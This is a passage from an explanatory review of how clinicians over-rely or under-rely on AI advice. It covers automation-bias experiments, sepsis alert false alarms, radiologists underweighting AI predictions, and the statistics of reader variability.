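The radiologists in both experiments changed their search in similar ways, but with opposite results. Concentrating on the marked regions saves effort and finds more cancers when the marks are in the right place, but it leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere. The radiologists in the second experiment also tended to look over more of the breast before switching on the marks, which may have protected them.

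### Accepting a wrong answer

The largest published effect of wrong AI advice comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, so that the supposed AI would seem reliable, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

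| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, without unaided readings as a baseline, so the gap of up to 60 points combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. A rating can also be wrong by one category without changing the patient's care. The harm is still hard to dismiss, because the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

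Another 2023 experiment, by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues, did include a baseline. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), clinicians read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, two of them without AI, and judged how likely it was that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

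Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports how accuracy changed with predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, which errs in a consistent way instead of at random. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with the standard model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and explanations did not prevent this harm.

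The loss from biased predictions was more than twice the gain from unbiased ones. If both effects stayed the same whatever the mix of cases, biased predictions would cancel the benefit once they made up about 28% of all predictions (4.4 ÷ 15.7). This is only a rough guide, because clinicians might become more careful as errors became more common. Still, a tool that works well for most patients can do net harm in a hospital where many patients belong to the group it misjudges.

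*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether physicians who know about language models' weaknesses can resist the models' errors. The trial, from the summer of 2025, included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

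Blinded assessors gave the physicians' diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group that received error-free AI recommendations and 73.3% in the group whose recommendations included errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the averages cover all six cases and the three without errors were unaffected, the loss on the three with errors would be about twice the overall difference.

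Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. Their 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless. It also does not show that flawed advice was worse than none. In another trial by researchers at the same university, LUMS, physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, the university reports. The two trials' scores are not directly comparable, but it remains possible that a tool with many errors still helped on balance.

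Physicians may change their minds because the AI draws their attention to something, or because they defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, both reasons were common when residents changed a rating after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly said that they trusted the AI over their first judgement. These are the residents' own explanations, which may not be accurate. The distinction matters because physicians who defer to the AI lose the chance to catch its errors by looking at the image again.

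Most of this evidence comes from experiments, but wrong output has also led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. This software is much older than current AI, so the problem does not depend on fluent text or a sophisticated model.

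### Why intensive care doctors rejected most unsafe doses

Clinicians do not always follow bad advice. In one study, 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care unit, which had a mannequin, a monitor, patient charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose a dose of fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because the dose was far too high or too low.

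The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% when it includes cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion, which would probably have prevented the dose. When the nurse then argued with them from a script, only two of the 38 physicians switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

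The rejection rate is encouraging, but it partly reflects general caution, since the physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Asking whether they would stop the machine may also have made them think about safety. And physicians evidently did not always ignore the advice they rejected. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, although the unsafe doses were further from what physicians would normally choose, which left more room for a shift.

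Eye-tracking showed that the physicians fixated more often on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe (960 fixations on average, against 700), but they did not look significantly more at the patient's other data. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from what they already knew. This works for a plainly extreme dose but would work less well for one that is wrong only because of something in the patient's chart.

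The contrast with mammography is probably due in large part to how plausible the errors were. An intensive care doctor can recognise a vasopressor dose outside the usual range, but a BI-RADS category one step too high looks like an ordinary judgement. The best evidence on plausibility comes from a study of language models by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, which AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reported in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in 27%.

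A well-argued rationale made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but it also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, this would raise that to about 53%. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking tumour of the chest lining for a different cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

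Physicians can also prefer the reasoning behind an answer that turns out to be wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without access to tools such as literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators. The version with tools was "agentic", meaning it chose which tools to use and showed the reader its steps. Three physicians assessed the results on 315 cases that required the model to interpret both images and text. They preferred the agentic reasoning in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, but the agentic model's final answer was right in only 110 of the 315. So in at least 155 cases the physicians preferred reasoning that had led to a wrong answer.

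Yan and colleagues also report over-reliance in 23.9% of the agentic model's wrong answers and 27.4% of those from the version without tools. Physicians in the study ranked three models' answers, including GPT-4o's, and "over-reliance" meant ranking a wrong answer first. They treated no patients and did not choose whether to accept an answer, so these figures provide little evidence about over-reliance in the usual sense. Some answer had to come first even if all three were wrong, and random ranking would have put each model first a third of the time. The difference between the two versions is also small enough that it could be due to chance. The answers date from June 2025, and newer models may make different errors.

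The results probably also differ because some AI outputs are easier to check than others. The intensive care doctors could compare the AI's dose with one they had written down moments earlier. A pathologist who doubts an estimate of tumour cells would have to count the cells, which takes too long for routine work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Clinicians may therefore over-rely more on a long summary of a patient's notes than on a single laboratory value, although the experiments here did not test this.

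Experience with the task also matters, at least for false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. The breast screening readers, who had long experience, also resisted false marks, but they missed cancers that the tool had not marked. Experience may therefore protect better against a false alarm than against a missing alert, because a mark shows the reader exactly what to check.

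Clinicians can follow wrong advice even when they are not short of time. The pathologists made as many harmful reversals without a countdown as with one. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than twelve minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But haste may make an error larger or reduce the chance of a second opinion.

These studies differ in several ways at once, including the patients, the AI's errors and the question that participants answered, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review for sonographers, notes that no such experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. A sonographer who defers to the AI may stop moving the probe and never record the image that would have exposed the error, and an experiment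 with stored images cannot detect this.

### Why a better AI can make its errors harder to catch

As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors, but clinicians may catch a smaller share of them, partly because the errors are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. He puts the rate of disease in a North American screening population at about 0.4%.

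Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 40 have cancer. Without AI, 1 in every 250 cases a reader examines contains a cancer. If an AI marks 36 of the cancers and a tenth of the healthy cases, about 8,970 cases are unmarked and 4 of them contain a cancer, or 1 in about 2,240. If a better AI marks 39 of the cancers, only one remains among almost 9,000 unmarked cases. A reader who checks the unmarked cases will almost always find nothing, and has little reason to expect a cancer in the next one.

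Finding each error also takes more time when the AI is more accurate. If a check takes two minutes and catches every error, a clinician spends 10 minutes per error found when the AI is wrong once in five cases, but 100 minutes when it is wrong once in 50. One with other patients waiting may reasonably check less. Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust implies that this is appropriate up to a point, but the remaining errors then get less scrutiny.

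Each of those errors may also be harder to recognise, because developers tend to find and fix the obvious failures first. A model that no longer recommends absurd doses may still give wrong advice about a patient with an unusual combination of diseases, and support it with a plausible explanation. The clinician may find the same patient difficult for the same reasons, and so miss the error.

Clinical data support parts of this argument. The study by Song and colleagues shows that a better rationale makes a wrong suggestion more persuasive. It does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the more accurate model was a different one and received different input. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* cites one study in which clinicians performed worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. *Augmentation or erosion*, published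 in October 2026, calls it plausible that fluent language models increase automation bias, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. Song's study comes close to such a test, though it compares better and worse rationales rather than language models and other tools.

There is also evidence that clinicians miss many AI errors even when errors are common, which suggests that a falling error rate cannot fully explain why they miss them. The AI was wrong in almost half of the cases in Taib and colleagues' study, and in 12 of the last 40 cases in Dratsch and colleagues' study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

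Even if clinicians catch a smaller share of errors when an AI is more accurate, a better AI will usually leave fewer errors uncorrected. Suppose an AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so that 80 get through. If a better AI is wrong in only 20 cases and clinicians catch just 20% of those errors, 16 get through, a reduction of four-fifths. The better AI could still do more harm overall if the remaining errors were much more serious.

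But the patients harmed by the remaining errors may not be the ones who would have been harmed without AI. In the breast screening experiment, readers working alone found most of the cancers that the tool missed, but they missed most of these cancers when they used the tool. A programme using AI could therefore find more cancers overall while missing some that its staff would have found without it, and a count of total errors would not show this.

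Researchers have not yet established how clinicians' vigilance changes at realistic error rates, partly because the experiment would be so large. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, each clinician would have to judge 1,000 cases to see 20 errors, so researchers insert errors more often. Even *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial that tested a warning system with the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 AI-trained physicians, included deliberate errors in three of six cases. Such trials show how clinicians respond to a newer model's style of answer, but not how they treat a tool that has been right for months.

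Most randomised trials of language models also use fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out. In a real consultation, an early AI suggestion can influence which questions the doctor asks and which tests she orders. If the suggestion is wrong, she may never collect the evidence that would have corrected it.

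## Why clinicians ignore AI advice that is right

A nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert and a radiologist who barely changes her mind after a correct AI finding both under-rely on AI, but probably for different reasons. The nurse may have learned from weeks of false alarms that the alerts are usually wrong. The radiologist may give the AI too little weight against her own reading even if she has never had a false alarm from it. Reducing false alarms would therefore help the nurse but might not change how the radiologist uses the AI.

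### Why most alerts are false when the disease is rare

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on two groups of 1,000 patients. Sepsis affects 5% of the first group and 1% of the second.

| | 5% have sepsis | 1% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 10 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 40 | 8 |
| Patients without sepsis | 950 | 990 |
| False flags (10% of these) | 95 | 99 |
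| Positive predictive value | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% | 8 ÷ 107 = 7% |

The number of correct flags falls by four-fifths, while the number of false flags hardly changes because most patients in both groups do not have sepsis.

In the second group, a nurse who assumes that an alert is probably false is well calibrated. If she examined all 107 flagged patients and judged every one correctly, she would dismiss 99 alerts, or 93%. A colleague who dismissed every alert without looking would have a rate of 100% and miss all eight patients with sepsis, but the two rates would look similar in a computer log. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of under-reliance unless someone also checks which alerts were right.

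Whether a 7% chance of sepsis justifies acting on an alert depends on what the action involves. If each bedside check takes two minutes, staff would spend about 27 minutes for each case they found, which seems worthwhile for a life-threatening condition. A nurse who reasonably doubts an alert can therefore still be wrong to ignore it. Giving antibiotics to all 107 patients, however, would expose 99 people to drugs they did not need.

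### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example is a model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63), compared with 50% for guessing. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to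 evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way may partly learn to detect signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit physicians and nurses. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds.

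Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. The revised model is clearly better, but roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

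At these hospitals, the share of flags that were correct (the positive predictive value) depended on the model's specificity as well as on how common sepsis was. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8% of encounters) than at Michigan (4.1%), yet more of MetroHealth's flags were correct (20% against 13%), because the model's specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan. A hospital therefore has to measure its own positive predictive value.

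Counting each patient once also understates the burden on staff, since one patient can trigger many alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals and hid its output from staff. When they counted each patient once, 14.5% of flags were correct. When they checked the scores every hour and asked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, only 4% of flags were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

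Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for repeated predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms often muted alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Local tuning would probably improve these figures.

All three studies measured the model's output, not clinicians' responses to it. They show that dismissing most of these alerts would be reasonable, but not how many correct alerts staff dismissed.

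### Alert fatigue and redundant alerts

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' attention to alerts after they have seen too many unnecessary ones. It can go further than a calibrated loss of trust, which would leave a nurse expecting most alerts to be false but still paying attention when the patient seems unwell. A fatigued nurse may close the alert before noticing which patient it concerns.

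In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital in 2022 about a sepsis alert that followed fixed rules. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 50 said that it fired too often and caused fatigue. Of the 67 who found the alert or a companion tool unhelpful, 75% complained of alerts for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% of alerts for patients already receiving treatment. Only 92 of the 673 trainees invited took part, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to respond. The survey recorded opinions, so it does not show that anyone missed a case.

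An alert for a patient already receiving treatment is correct and counts as a success in the positive predictive value. But a doctor who ordered antibiotics an hour ago gains nothing from it and does no harm by dismissing it. In the 2021 Michigan data, the original Epic model flagged 843 sepsis cases, and in about 660 of them the patient received timely antibiotics. An alert might have prompted earlier treatment in only 183, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Counting every dismissal of a correct alert as under-reliance would greatly overstate the harm.

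Some clinicians make the same complaint about machine-learning tools. *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of tools in routine use, several of them for sepsis, including the Sepsis Watch programme. Some clinicians believed that AI improved their decisions, others said that it only confirmed what they already thought, and others found it useless. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, suggests that predictions are more welcome when the patient's data are hard to interpret or when the alert comes with a specific action.

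The revised Epic model may give clinicians more new information than the original did. In the cases it caught, its first alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before any order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, depending on the health system. But Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. The data therefore leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, for whom an alert would matter most.

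Distrust can also pass from teachers to students. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about the automated readings that electrocardiogram machines print. Most reported bad experiences with the readings, and several had learned as students or junior doctors to disregard them. One said that ignoring the automated reading was "probably the first thing you get taught". This advice protects against false diagnoses like those that led other clinicians to prescribe unnecessary heart drugs. But clinicians who follow it also discard correct readings and may not notice when a newer program is better. Those interviewed were broadly positive about future AI if it proved accurate, so they seem to distrust a particular product more than computers in general.

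### Radiologists who underweighted AI predictions

False alarms probably don't explain the results of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The 227 professional radiologists in the study first reviewed information about the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output. Only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end considered the AI inaccurate.

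The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, gave a probability for each abnormality. Accuracy here means agreement with reference diagnoses from a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and an ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86%.

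The radiologists did use the predictions, which brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. But on average their estimates became no more accurate, because they improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought estimates 4% closer to the panel's diagnosis.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

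log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before seeing the AI

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the probability of its prediction if the patient has the disease, divided by the probability of the same prediction if the patient doesn't. Someone who combines the information correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own assessment (d). The radiologists' d was 0.88 and their b was lower, a pattern Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

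Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist puts one patient's probability at 20%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the two estimates were based on separate evidence, the correct combined probability would be about 49%, because each is an independent reason to think this patient is more likely than average to have the disease. A radiologist who gave the AI's evidence half its proper weight would arrive at 33%.

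But the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction are based on the same X-ray, and perhaps on the same shadow in it. The prediction then adds less information than an independent one would, and the correct probability might be only 27%. The radiologist who settled on 33% has adjusted her estimate too much, even though she underweighted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also found this second error. Their participants behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading.

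The analysis implies that if radiologists had only given the AI's predictions too little weight, they would have benefited less from the AI, but their decisions would not have become worse. Decisions can become worse when radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence. Telling them to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough, and could do harm where the AI mostly repeats what they have already seen.

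Agarwal and colleagues compare the underweighting to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described this reluctance in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. The comparison is loose. The radiologists were willing to use the predictions, and no group received the same probabilities from a human colleague, so the experiment does not show that they discounted the advice because it came from a machine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found automation neglect. Its estimates suggest that people give more weight to an AI they believe is more accurate, so they may neglect its advice because they misjudge its accuracy, which fits the results at least as well as a dislike of algorithms.

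Reluctance to accept AI findings may also fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates can't show which happened without an independent assessment of each scan. Radiologists in practice may also have legal reasons to follow or reject the AI that don't apply to those reading old X-rays for an experiment.

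### Physicians who scored below GPT-4 alone

Advice from language models can go unused. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

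The physicians may not have received the advice that earned GPT-4 its 92%, so the gap between 76% and 92% may not reflect under-reliance. The researchers refined their instructions to the model over several attempts and gave it each case together with the questions, whereas the physicians decided for themselves what to ask. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not test whether the physicians dismissed correct suggestions. The scoring gave points for written evidence, which may also have favoured GPT-4, because a physician with about ten minutes per case may not write down everything she knows.

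Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, removed some of these obstacles. They used the same cases and scoring with a customised GPT-4. The 70 physicians pasted in the full case, and the model could list where its assessment agreed and disagreed with theirs and comment on both. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who first answered alone scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87% according to the main results, but 90% according to the abstract. Its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant.

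A fixed unwillingness to accept AI advice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found. The two trials don't show what does explain it, because they differed in several ways. The second took place a year after the first, and more of its physicians were frequent users of generative AI.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the physician's answer sometimes influenced the AI's opinion, even though the AI had been instructed to form it independently. If the AI moves closer to the physician's view, she has fewer chances to reject correct advice, so she would appear to under-rely on the AI less without having become any better at using it.

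Other trials also found a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. The gain was much larger in the GPT-4o trial by researchers at LUMS in Pakistan. All of these models are much weaker than those available in late 2026. As models improve, they will be right in a larger share of their disagreements with physicians, so physicians who keep discounting their advice as much as before will lose more by doing so.

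### Is under-reliance more common than over-reliance?

Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found more under-reliance than over-reliance when 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with AI. Each team answered a question, saw suggestions from two AI systems and gave a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI systems repeated the team's wrong answer.

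The opposite error was more common in another part of the same tournament, where teams decided in advance whether to let an AI answer without them. They left the AI active for too long more often than they deactivated it too early. So the more common error depended on the kind of decision, even with the same people and AI systems.

Medical experiments also point in both directions.

| Participants | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
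|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists rating skin images | 90% | 14% |
| Intensive care doctors choosing doses | 29% | 17% |
| Nurses and physicians judging written cases | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable because the dermatologists' figures, unlike the others, leave out cases where their initial answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong. Strict scoring may also have inflated the dermatologists' 90%. Still, the percentages differ too much to support a general rule that clinicians reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

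Counting errors can also give a different answer from comparing error rates. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them and the clinician in 20. If she rejects 30% of the right advice and accepts 60% of the wrong advice, she makes 24 errors of under-reliance and 12 of over-reliance. Under-reliance is twice as common, even though she is more likely to accept a given piece of wrong advice than to reject a given piece of right advice. With an accurate AI, under-reliance may therefore be the more common error even among clinicians who are easily misled.

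A clinician who rejects correct AI advice and keeps her own wrong answer leaves the patient no worse off than without the tool, while one who gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one harms a patient she would have treated correctly alone. Either error can leave sepsis untreated, but a hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool has reason to count them separately.

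## How the effect of AI differs from one clinician to another

A tool that helps clinicians on average can still make some of them perform worse. Suppose ten radiologists start reading mammograms with AI. Eight gain 6 percentage points of sensitivity and two lose 4, so the average gain is 4 points. But the two who lose may be the busiest and read 40% of all cases. Out of every 1,000 women with cancer, the other eight see 600 and find 36 more cancers than before, while these two see 400 and find 16 fewer. The average gain per patient is then 2 points rather than 4, and the two busy radiologists' patients would be better off without the AI.

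Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings after seeing AI output. Some residents mostly raised the category and others mostly lowered it. If a tool leads one resident to recall more women and another to recall fewer, the department's recall rate may stay the same even though many women receive different care.

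*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that specialists using a language model corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses. The benefit outweighed the harm for every specialist, though the size of the net benefit varied. Clinicians also differ in how much they edit an AI-drawn contour, and a single clinician's response to AI can change over months.

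### Separating the clinician's effect from the AI's

Researchers usually measure these differences in a reader study, also called a multi-reader multi-case study. Each reader scores each case, with and without AI, for how likely the disease is, and a statistical model divides the score into parts:

score = mean + AI effect + reader + case + (reader × AI) + (case × AI) + (reader × case) + (reader × case × AI) + error

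| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| AI effect | AI raises every reader's scores for cancers by the same amount |
| Reader | One radiologist gives cancers higher scores than her colleagues do, with or without AI |
| Case | One cancer is obvious to everyone |
| Reader × AI | AI raises one radiologist's scores for cancers more than another's |
| Case × AI | AI helps everyone more with one cancer than with another |
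| Reader × case | One radiologist is unusually good at recognising one particular cancer |
| Reader × case × AI | AI helps one radiologist with one particular cancer |
| Error | The same radiologist would give a different score on another day |

The reader × AI part is operator variability. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, describe a standard version of this model for comparing any two imaging tests. They note that researchers cannot separate the last two parts unless readers score the same images again under the same conditions, which is rarely done because of the cost.

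A radiologist who gives every patient a higher score is not more accurate, so the model needs separate values for patients with and without the disease. Many studies simplify the problem by first reducing each reader's scores to one measure of accuracy, such as the AUC, and then modelling that:

accuracy = mean + AI effect + reader + (reader × AI) + error

The error now includes chance variation from the cases the study used. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain how to interpret the reader × AI part of this model, whose variance is half the variance of the readers' true gains. A variance of 0.00033, for example, means that the true gains of the middle 95% of readers span about 0.10 on the AUC scale, perhaps from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.08.

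To estimate this variance, researchers calculate each reader's gain and then the variance of the gains. Some of that variance is due to chance, because each reader's accuracy would have been different with other patients or on another day. Researchers subtract an estimate of the chance part, which they can get by recalculating accuracy many times, leaving out a different case each time. Half of what remains is the reader × AI variance.

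Chance can account for much of the variation in gains between radiologists. Suppose that the ten radiologists each read 100 cancers twice and change their verdict on 20 of them. Chance alone would give each radiologist's gain a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4.5 points. The ten gains in the example have a standard deviation of 4.2. If a real study produced them, they would be compatible with a tool whose true effect is the same 4-point gain for every radiologist.

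With few readers, the estimated standard deviation of their gains is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five readers, 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and 0.9 to 1.1 times with 140. Subtracting the variation due to chance adds further uncertainty, which these intervals do not include.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for a study whose average result should apply to other readers. Four is far too few to measure how much readers differ. Applying the result to other readers also requires more cases. In an example comparing two types of MRI, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a five-reader study needs 213 cases if its conclusion is to cover other readers, but only 126 if it covers just those five. Some AI studies, such as *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, treat their readers as a sample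 from a larger population. But Hillis and Schartz observed in 2018 that papers rarely published the variances from such analyses, so researchers may have estimated how much readers differ many times without reporting it.

### Why weak readers can appear to gain most

Suppose two equally skilled radiologists would each find 70% of cancers in the long run. In a test with 50 cancers and no AI, one happens to find 31 and the other 39. They then repeat the test with an AI that has no effect. Each can expect to find 35, so the one who found 31 will seem to gain 8 percentage points and the one who found 39 will seem to lose 8. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

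Researchers can avoid overstating how much less skilled radiologists gain from AI by measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared results with and without this separation. When the same cases were used for both measurements, each extra point of error without AI seemed to add about 0.36 points of improvement with it. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

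Many small studies report that weak readers gain the most from AI, but do not take this precaution. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, for example, three radiologists looked for a type of bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. With AI, the specificity of the radiologist who had scored lowest on that measure rose from 55% to about 93%. Such a large rise is unlikely to be luck, but one radiologist's result is not enough to show that weak readers generally gain more.

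### 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays

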